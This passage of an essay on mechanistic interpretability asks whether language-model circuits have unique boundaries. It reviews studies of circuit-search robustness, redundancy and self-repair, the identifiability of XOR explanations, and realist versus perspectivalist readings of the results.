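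### Which choices belong to the question?

A moderate perspectivalist will want to know how many of the seven choices change the question. The table gives Mahale's results when one choice is fixed across analysts and the other six vary. The last column applies the previous section's rule that a choice belongs to the question only if someone could want to know about it.

| Choice made the same way | Options | Pairs that still disagree | Part of the question? |
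|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% | Yes: it defines success |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% | Partly: it defines "without this part" |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% | Usually not |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% | Yes: it is the tolerance |
| Corruption of prompts | 4 | 70.9% | Yes: it sets the contrast case |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% | Yes: it is part of the phenomenon |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% | No |

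The choice of metric has the largest effect, and it is clearly part of the question being asked. Sufficiency normally measures how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves on its own, while comprehensiveness measures how much removing the circuit damages the behaviour. Removing a handful of edges can damage a behaviour that those edges could not produce alone. Almost all the specifications that used comprehensiveness yielded a circuit (3,947 of 3,960), but only 877 of the 3,960 that used sufficiency did, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52 per cent of the circuits Mahale compared, although it was one of four metrics. Much of the study compares circuits that damage the behaviour when removed with circuits that can produce it alone, and nobody should expect these to coincide.

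How much a choice changes the circuit depends on whether we measure the circuit's size or the statements derived from it. The combination of ablation and corruption accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and the metric for only 0.7 per cent. Yet fixing the metric does much more than fixing the ablation to make the derived statements agree. A regulator who required everyone to use the same ablation, because it has the largest effect on size, would hardly reduce the disagreement between statements.

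The figures in the table can't separate moderate from strong perspectivalism, because even when one choice is fixed, the others can still change the question. A comparison that could separate them would fix the metric, threshold, ablation, corruption and prompt variant, and vary only the search objective and the seed. In Mahale's design, that would leave at most 30 specifications in each group. If the specifications within a group still produced different circuits that did equally well, that would be good evidence for the strong view.

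### When a statement is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such a statement is reliable enough for an official document, which he calls filability. Analysts list all the specifications that a competent person could defend, with a published source for each option. They run them all, derive a statement from each circuit by a fixed program, and find the share that agree on the commonest statement:

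$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

The statement is filable at tolerance α if π\* ≥ 1 − α. At a tolerance of 0.05, at least 95 per cent of specifications must agree. The IOI statements reached 41.1 per cent, which falls short of the 80 per cent required at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 0.20. The simplest statement he tested had two versions, and the more common one reached 72.9 per cent, which is also too low.

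A regulator can apply this rule without deciding which specification is correct. It suits a perspectivalist who doubts that any specification is correct, but a realist can also use it, since wide agreement is some evidence that a method has found something real.

However, a statement could pass the test and still be false. If every specification on the list ignored the MLP blocks, all of them could agree on a statement that overlooks half of the mechanism. Failing the test doesn't show that no statement is correct, because the list may mix several questions that each have a definite answer. The outcome also depends on who draws up the list. A provider who wants to pass has a reason to keep it short, and a critic can lower π\* by adding a poor but published method. Mahale requires a source for each option, but this only partly limits the problem.

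These results come from a single author's study of one small model and one task, and we don't know whether they hold for larger models. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from another family. The number of discarded specifications is also a concern, because the threshold rule removed them very unevenly.

### The same task with different words

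Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs. They used a copying task in which a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands according to how often each word occurs in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition mixed the bands according to those frequencies. The same rule solves the task in every band.

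The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they generated three sets of prompts under each of five conditions and searched for a circuit in each set, which gave 75 circuits. They used the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, which removes an edge whenever doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. They set one threshold per model. In the models above 70 million parameters, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, so these circuits are much better matched in quality than Mahale's.

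Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band, found with new sets of prompts, overlapped only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.39. The band has a measurable effect on which edges the algorithm selects, but most of the difference between circuits appears even when researchers repeat the search with new prompts from the same band.

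The researchers tested whether the edges found for only one band help that band more than the others. They started with the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, such as rare words, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. The other bands improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as the band the edges came from. Without the core, the added edges could not perform the task at all.

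The researchers then relaxed the definition of the core to include edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M parameters, this larger core closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. They call the overall pattern phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised for certain words but don't work in specialised ways.

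The largest model is an exception to this interchangeability. Its circuits found with less common words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but those found with common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on less common ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for less common words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That seems plausible, and in a second task, which tests whether a verb agrees with its subject, the circuits for less common words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry mostly reversed. Even so, a circuit that loses 20 points of accuracy on less common words is not an exact substitute for one that works on both kinds.

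### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

A failure to find specialised circuits would mean little if the tests could never find any. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the later attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and ablating the later MLP blocks did the reverse. So these six used different components for the two rules, which the researchers knew before searching for circuits.

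The same circuit search detected the difference in all six. Circuits found in repeated searches for one rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. More importantly, the edges specific to one rule did nothing for the other. The control shows that the transfer test can fail when it should, at least in small models deliberately divided into two mechanisms. It can't show that the test would detect subtler differences in a large model trained on ordinary text.

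The control also shows that overlap alone is a poor guide to whether circuits differ in mechanism. Two different mechanisms had an overlap of 0.21, but in Pythia-1.4b, repeated searches for the same behaviour on the same kind of word gave an overlap of 0.39. We cannot tell from these numbers that the first reflects a difference in mechanism and the second does not.

### Keeping a whole component or a single edge

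Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level tests, a common way of testing circuits, conceal these differences. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If the circuit includes one edge from a head to a later MLP, for example, the test also keeps all of that head's other outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit and ablates all the others.

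The strict core contains only edges found in all five conditions. Its accuracy was between 22 and 85 percentage points higher in the source-level test than in the other test, and the difference was largest in the largest model. The extra accuracy came from edges outside the core. Most circuit studies have evaluated circuits in this more generous way, so some published circuits, if we take their lists of edges literally, may be much less faithful than they appear.

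Here, the grain of analysis affects how many circuits there seem to be. Different sets of edges can start from the same heads, and a source-level test then treats them as a single circuit. A researcher who only wants to know which heads take part may therefore get a fairly stable answer, while one who wants to know which connections those heads use gets a different answer each time. A moderate perspectivalist can accept both results, since the two researchers have asked different questions. But the second question is also reasonable, and repeated searches gave different answers to it.

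### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues titled their paper *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Whether many circuits can be one mechanism depends on what makes two mechanisms the same. If a mechanism is just a set of edges, two different sets are two mechanisms, however similarly they behave. But on the philosophers' minimal definition, a mechanism is an arrangement of parts and activities, so two diagrams can describe the same arrangement at one level while differing in the details below it.

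The researchers found roughly this. Models copy a sequence by a known two-step mechanism, in which induction heads use what previous token heads have recorded to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Between 85 and 100 per cent of this mechanism belongs to the strict core. In Pythia-1b, the core includes every head that the researchers labelled an induction head. The edges specific to one band come disproportionately from heads that attend mostly to the start of the prompt or spread their attention widely. So the circuits largely share the copying steps but differ in what surrounds them.

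The researchers offer three explanations for the remaining differences. The search may be unstable, so that repeating it gives a different result. Several minimal circuits may be able to do the same job. Or the network may contain several independent pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. The researchers think their evidence directly supports the first two explanations and is only consistent with the third. A realist can treat instability as a flaw in the search method, and can say that the true circuit includes all the independent pathways. The second explanation is the hardest for realism, because several circuits then meet the accepted standard and that standard gives no reason to choose one over the others.

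Some of the other evidence for a single mechanism is weaker than it appears. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, and copying within a band worked no better. But copying worked best in the later layers (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the stream may already contain the finished answer. Two mechanisms that computed the answer differently could both leave it there in the same form. The transfer tests are better evidence because they concern the edges the model uses to reach the answer.

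### What a kappa near zero shows

Mahale considers whether his own circuits might also be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, in which case the disagreements between statements would matter much less. His answer relies on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance. Here the judges are two circuits, and each prompt counts as right or wrong for each of them. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

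$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and therefore not interchangeable.

The first half of this conclusion is correct, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose two circuits are each right on 950 of 1,000 prompts. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.95² of the prompts and both wrong on 0.05², so they would agree on 90.5 per cent. The table shows how kappa depends on how many of the 50 errors each circuit makes are shared.

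| Where the errors fall | Prompts on which the circuits agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| On the same 50 prompts | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Independently of each other | 905 | 0.00 |
| On entirely different prompts | 900 | −0.05 |

In all three cases, both circuits give the right answer on at least 900 prompts. Kappa hardly reflects this, because it discounts the agreement expected from the circuits' high accuracy alone and measures only whether they tend to fail on the same prompts. A kappa near zero may therefore mean only that two good circuits make their few mistakes on different prompts.

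That would still be some evidence that the circuits differ, because if they used the same process, we might expect the same prompts to be hard for both. But the ablated parts of the network also affect the output, and Mahale's specifications replace them with different values. When a decision is close, this could produce different outputs in different tests even if the circuits contained the same central mechanism.

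Accuracy varied with circuit size from 51 to 95 per cent, while kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. If a circuit counts as right when it ranks the correct name above the wrong one, guessing would score 50 per cent, so circuits at the bottom of the range hardly perform the task. Low kappa between two such circuits doesn't show that there are two mechanisms for identifying the indirect object, since neither circuit seems to identify it on its own.

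The same calculation applies to Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They report that, in models above 70M parameters, pairs of circuits are both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, and they take this as evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. But the circuits' average accuracies lie between 0.88 and 0.96, so chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 79 to 92 per cent. Their kappa values may therefore be close to zero as well. On this measure, the two studies could have found much the same thing and drawn opposite conclusions, neither of which the measure supports.

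A more informative test would apply the copying task's method to Mahale's circuits. One could take only the circuits that perform IOI well on their own, fix their size, and identify the edges they share. If each circuit's remaining edges improved the shared core in the same way, the circuits would probably be variants of one mechanism. If those edges helped only under the specification that selected them, that would suggest the specifications had picked out different things.

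Their different search methods are another reason not to treat the studies as direct rivals. Mahale's searches mostly rank edges by gradient-based estimates of how much each one matters. In the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, a method of this kind recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while their main method recovered 79 to 99 per cent with circuits of the same size. Mahale used a different task and different models, but part of the disagreement among his small circuits may come from searches that don't find good ones.

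### Keeping only what survives

If individual searches are unreliable, researchers can combine several. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts from an attribution graph, whose nodes are features (properties of the input that a network is held to represent) and whose edges estimate how strongly one feature directly affects another on a particular prompt. Researchers usually prune such a graph with one pair of thresholds, for nodes and for edges. Parekh prunes it under *B* different pairs and gives each edge *e* a stability score,

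$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[e \in E^{(b)}],$$

where *E*<sup>(b)</sup> is the set of edges that survives the *b*-th pair. Edges that survive every time form the core, edges that survive at least half the time are contingent, and the rest count as noise.

Parekh combines strict thresholds for nodes with loose ones for edges, and the reverse, so that the settings don't simply run from strict to loose. If each setting kept everything that the stricter ones kept, the core would be identical to the strictest circuit.

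Across nine such settings, the circuits overlapped by 0.33 on average in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, so thresholds alone can change a circuit substantially. The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. To test whether the core mattered causally, Parekh copied its activations from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57 per cent as far towards that answer as copying every surviving node did. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20 per cent as far.

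This core seems to contain important parts, but its boundary depends on which settings Parekh includes, and adding a stricter one can only shrink it. That makes it harder for a realist to claim that the core is the real circuit. All the settings also estimate effects in the same way, so an error in that method could persist across all of them. Parekh accepts that the scores describe robustness only within the chosen settings.

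Redundancy causes a further problem. If half of the settings keep one pathway and half keep another that does the same job, the core contains neither. Something like this seems to happen in the copying task. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions retain only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in three or more restore nearly all of it. But the three-condition minimum is another threshold, which researchers chose because it worked.

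Combining searches is less necessary when researchers agree on a method. Seth and colleagues repeated a search with the same method and settings on three samples of prompts, for two tasks in six models from different families. The circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 on average. This is high, but it is the overlap of whole components, which tend to be more stable than edges. The circuits were also large. In Llama-3.2-1B they kept 70 per cent of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54 (0.49/0.91). If the other circuits were as large, the search was consistent, but less so than the raw figures suggest.

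Changing the method had a much larger effect. For IOI in GPT-2 small, three related methods ranked 60 to 67 per cent of a standard list of 15 IOI heads among their own top components. A fourth method ranked none of these heads in its top 15, and 12 of its 15 were MLP blocks, yet its circuit scored well for faithfulness under both kinds of ablation. This shows that two methods can disagree completely about which components matter most. It does not show that GPT-2 small has an entirely separate IOI circuit, because the faithful circuit probably contained many more than these 15 components and may have included the standard heads at lower ranks. The importance of MLPs is unsurprising, since the original 26-head circuit left them out by choice.

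### The case for the moderate view

The evidence favours moderate perspectivalism over boundary realism. Much of the variation in Mahale's study comes from circuit size, the metric and other choices that help to define the question, and agreement improves considerably when size is fixed. Seth and colleagues obtained stable components once they had settled on a method. If the methods were all estimating the same boundary, one would expect them to converge, and they don't. A realist can reply that one boundary is correct and that all the current methods estimate it poorly, but must then say which metric or tolerance is the right one. The recurrence of some parts, such as the induction heads in the copying task, supports realism about those parts but gives much less support to any particular boundary around them.

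The best evidence for strong perspectivalism comes from repeated searches in the copying task, which used different prompts but the same model, frequency band, algorithm and threshold. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits found for a band. Yet circuits did about as well on the prompts from another search as on their own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. The searches drew different boundaries for what seems to be the same question, and we can't choose between them on accuracy.

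A moderate perspectivalist can reply that the three searches used different samples of prompts, and that each sample gives only a noisy estimate of which edges matter. The algorithm also adds some noise, since the researchers found that it could return slightly different circuits even with identical seeds. As the samples grow, the circuits should become nearly identical if sampling causes the differences, but their overlap should level off well before then if several sets of edges perform equally well.

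## Whether a fixed question and method leave only one circuit

To distinguish moderate from strong perspectivalism, we need a case where several circuits are equally correct even though the question and method are fixed and noise doesn't affect the result.

The simplest candidate is an OR of two paths, *a* and *b*, where the output is on whenever at least one path is on. Suppose both are on, and a researcher tries removing them.

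| Paths removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | On |
| *a* | On |
| *b* | On |
| *a* and *b* | Off |

Either path suffices, so neither is necessary. As with the earlier redundant pathways, completeness requires the circuit {*a*, *b*}. This circuit also meets Wang and colleagues' version of minimality, since each path makes a difference once the other is removed. But there are two smallest faithful circuits, {*a*} and {*b*}.

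Which of the two paths a search finds can depend on something as trivial as the order in which it tests them. An algorithm that removes one path at a time, and puts it back only if the output changes, will drop whichever path it tests first and keep the other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar sensitivity in GPT-2. They ran Conmy and colleagues' algorithm on the IOI task several times at the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits had about 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. Redundancy may not be the only cause of this variation. Still, the order of testing can't be part of the question, because nobody is trying to learn about it.

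A researcher might want to know either the smallest circuit or the complete one, and the question can specify which. But if it asks for the smallest, {*a*} and {*b*} still tie. A moderate perspectivalist can compare this to asking for the shortest route between opposite corners of a city block, where the map determines that there are exactly two. This is a fair reply when the tied circuits are merely alternatives, but much less convincing if they give conflicting accounts of how the network works.

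### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, explanations are identifiable if the accepted standards leave only one valid explanation of a behaviour.

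The researchers trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one input is true. A full explanation has to include the algorithm the network uses, as a combination of logic gates, and the location of each gate in the network.

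Some interpretability methods first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its neurons do. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no errors. For each one, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations.

Other methods start from a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. The test is a form of activation patching. A researcher gives one step of the algorithm the value it would have on another input, copies in the corresponding activations from the network's run on that input, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs match, and the researchers required it to be 100 per cent.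 They tried two of the 56 suitable formulas for XOR in this example.

| What comes first | What might be unique | Result for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The circuit | 85 circuits without errors |
| Place | The interpretation of a given circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithm | The algorithm | Both candidates matched perfectly |
| Algorithm | The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect matches across the two |

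The place-first strategy alone gave 45,543 explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the place-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. No network had just one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had just one match between an algorithm and a location. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

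They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This is weaker evidence because they couldn't list the circuits in the earlier layers, and if those layers have no valid circuits, the whole network has none either.

### Do these explanations conflict?

Most philosophers accept that a phenomenon can have several explanations if these serve different goals or simplify it in different ways. Méloux and colleagues exclude these harmless cases by calling two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a simplification strategy but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Incompatible explanations of this kind are very close to what a strong perspectivalist needs to support their view.

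However, explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be true. The claim that one circuit can compute XOR on its own contradicts the same claim about another circuit only if each adds that the network computes XOR nowhere else. The count of 85 may also include circuits that contain others, since the researchers required only faithfulness at this stage, and adding an edge that causes no errors to an error-free circuit gives another error-free circuit. The completeness criterion might rule out many of them.

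Different interpretations of the same neurons conflict more directly. The appendix lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network, and the first two differ only about the output neuron. Call the two neurons that feed it *P* and *Q*. According to one interpretation, the output neuron computes "not *P*" and ignores *Q*. According to the other, it computes "*Q* and not *P*". Working through the gates gives these values:

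| Inputs | *P* | *Q* | not *P* | *Q* and not *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interpretations agree on every input because *P* and *Q* are never both 0. But a researcher could force that combination by copying *P*'s activation from the input 0, 1 into a run on 1, 1. One interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0, so at most one is right. The place-first strategy counts both as valid only because it doesn't test this combination. This suggests that further experiments would rule out some of the 45,543 explanations. They probably wouldn't leave only one, since the algorithm-first strategy already uses such interventions and still left 159.

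Méloux and colleagues don't insist that explanations be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be enough for that purpose, but they think non-uniqueness becomes a problem if the explanation is supposed to provide understanding. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

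They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison seems too pessimistic for networks, because researchers can read and change every activation, which gives them far more evidence for choosing between explanations than the network's outputs alone.

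### Two IOI circuits with almost nothing in common

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives. Chen and colleagues searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing edges that the search had already selected. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9 per cent. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

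The two circuits are not independent paths like *a* and *b*. If they were, the second should have taken over when the researchers removed the first from the full network. Instead, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the other edges in the network interfere with what remains of the second circuit.

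Further results suggest that the shared edges matter. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 circuits found in this way, only 11 appeared in all 20. Random circuits of the same size would almost never share even one edge across all 20, though the researchers take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7 per cent. Removing any one of the three from the full network made almost no difference, but removing all three reduced accuracy to 31.2 per cent.

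Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. They split the IOI prompts by the order in which the two names first appear, and for each half they found a good circuit without the three edges. But for the full set of prompts, no search that excluded all three edges found a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. A moderate perspectivalist can say that splitting the prompts changes the phenomenon.

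The three edges form a single path from the input, through the first MLP, into the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and on to the output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identify this head as one of the negative heads, which lower the scores of names they attend to. Its query and key inputs are among the edges set to zero, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score about twice as much, and Mary would win. If that is how the three-edge circuit works, it solves the task by a much cruder method than the one Wang and colleagues describe. In the intact network, other inputs direct the head's attention, so a circuit that gives the right answers on its own may not be how the network gets them.

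The success criterion makes it easier for different circuits to pass, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. With a different search method, the two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the search optimised for choosing the right name, and 0.340 when it optimised for matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The more demanding question made the circuits considerably more alike, as a moderate perspectivalist would expect, but there was still more than one.

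Chen and colleagues also give a general reason to expect many circuits. Suppose a circuit's effect on the output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,491 that different choices are bound to have nearly the same sum. As long as the right name leads by a comfortable margin, small differences between the sums won't change the answer. This explains how very different circuits can give the same output, but a realist could object that a set of edges isn't necessarily a mechanism just because its contributions have the right total.

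### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

A narrower search can be exhaustive even in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model has to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 MLP neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question, the model's answer changed to "Simba". Yavuz tested up to 11 such questions in each of three small models. The answer changed to the intermediate one for most of them, and copying 12 random neurons never had this effect.

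Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. Flipping the answer rarely required all twelve, and in many chains two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it.

| Model | Chains that all 12 neurons flip | Of these, chains with disjoint flipping subsets | Size of smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
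| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Simple addition may explain most of these subsets, even though they look like the two paths in the OR example. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits, and patching any one of four neurons reduces the lead by 1.1. Patching any two neurons then flips the answer, so there are disjoint pairs that each flip it. If the lead is 3 logits, it takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz found that adding up single-neuron effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, though subsets usually did somewhat less than the sum.

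This would also explain why disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The confident chains may also differ in other ways.

Disjoint subsets that contribute to one combined push are only weak evidence for strong perspectivalism. If any six of ten people can lift a piano, we would hardly say that there are 210 mechanisms for lifting it. The neurons also suffice to change an answer, which is different from producing the original one. But the results do undermine a common kind of claim. Patching these 12 neurons may change the answer, but that doesn't show that the behaviour depends on those 12, or on any particular part of them.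 The results also cover only the 12 selected neurons, so we can't infer from them how many alternatives exist elsewhere in the model.

In a separate experiment, the choice of ablation determined whether a group of neurons seemed to matter. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The model relied on these activations, but apparently not for information about a particular country, since they were almost constant across questions.

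A moderate perspectivalist can say that researchers answer different questions with the two ablations. Setting the neurons to zero tests whether the model depends on their signal, while resampling tests whether the signal distinguishes one prompt from another. Chen and colleagues' circuits had to work with everything else set to zero, so some of their edges may only supply constants of this sort.

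### Backup heads and self-repair

Some redundancy appears only when researchers damage a network. The eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-known case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing the three regular name movers. On their prompts, the logit difference dropped only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they kept the backups from compensating by holding them at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

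Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which should favour networks with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts and ablated one attention layer at a time. Often a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely token lowered it by less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

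They illustrate self-repair with a toy model. Let *u* be the input, let *x* be a component that normally equals *u*, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Normally *x* contributes everything and *f* contributes nothing. If we set *x* to zero, *f* supplies *u* instead, so the output doesn't change. The direct effect of *x* is therefore large, but the total effect of removing it is zero.

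It is unclear why training produces this, since a model in use never has its layers ablated. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break components, which would make tolerating the damage useful.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for individual heads on ordinary training text, not only on special prompts, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overcorrecting. Self-repair can also happen without a backup component taking over. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in the IOI task to the two negative heads, which suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted and so suppress it less when those heads are missing.

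Something similar may occur in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers added to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and the size of the correction depended on the size of that addition. Ablating a layer in such a model would also reduce the next layer's correction, so the output would partly recover even without a backup. But this can't explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the effect.

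McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation. Philosophers of causation discuss a parallel case with two marksmen. If both fire together and either shot alone would have killed the victim, they are like the two paths in the OR example. If the second fires only when the first misses, and the first hits, then only the first caused the death, even though the victim would have died anyway. Perfectly dormant backups are like this second marksman. There is a definite answer about what produced the output on a given occasion, and it excludes the backups. They belong in the circuit only if the question also covers what the network would do after damage.

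### What a realist can reply

A realist could say that the mechanism is the whole redundant set, so the circuit in the OR example is {*a*, *b*} and the IOI circuit includes the backups. To find the missing parts, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact network and once with a chosen primary set removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with at most 67 per cent for methods that used only the intact network. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced its completeness gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

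That gap alone would not have identified the backups. A rival method selected heads that reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but removing those heads affected the model quite differently from removing the documented backups. The redundant set also depends on what the researchers remove first. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the backups no better than chance. A realist who wants the whole set would therefore have to consider every possible removal.

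A larger problem is that the set may keep growing. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits together contain 7,382 edges, about 23 per cent of the network, and further searches would presumably add more. If the realist includes all these edges, the circuit has a boundary, but it no longer explains much about how the model picks out "Mary".

Another reply is that the mechanism is the whole class of equivalent circuits, just as many different strings of characters can be the same computer program. This works best when the circuits share an algorithm, as the interchangeable circuits for common and rare words seem to. It is less promising for Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, where the circuits carry out different algorithms and may share little besides the behaviour. Someone also has to decide what makes two circuits equivalent, for instance which prompts and interventions they must respond to in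 the same way. And the realist has to give up the claim that the mechanism is in a particular place, which leaves realism about what the network computes but not about a circuit's boundary.

The remaining reply is that current standards are too lax and that stricter ones would leave a single circuit. Several results above support it. Requiring completeness settles the OR example, a new intervention would separate two of the XOR interpretations, and matching all the model's probabilities made IOI circuits more alike. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing from causal abstraction, a theory that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

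Stricter standards take a lot of computation to apply. Checking completeness for a circuit of 26 heads means comparing it with the network under 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations of removed heads. Stricter standards may also rule out every small circuit. The published IOI circuit fails the harder completeness tests, and only the whole network is certain to pass a standard that requires a perfect match under every intervention. Exactly one small circuit may meet some intermediate standard, but so far nobody has found such a standard for a language model. If researchers chose one because it left a single circuit, the realist would still have to show that the uniqueness came from the network and not from the choice of standard.

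## Whether the network supplies the parts from which circuits are built

The circuits compared so far were all selected from parts that researchers fixed before the search began, usually attention heads, MLP blocks or the edges between them. If the network supplies those parts, a realist can at least say that a circuit's boundary runs between real units. If researchers choose them, the boundary already depends on that choice before anyone picks a threshold or an ablation. Franklin-Hall showed, by dividing a neuron into quarters, that true causal claims alone don't single out the right parts, so a realist needs some other way to find them.

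### Five candidates

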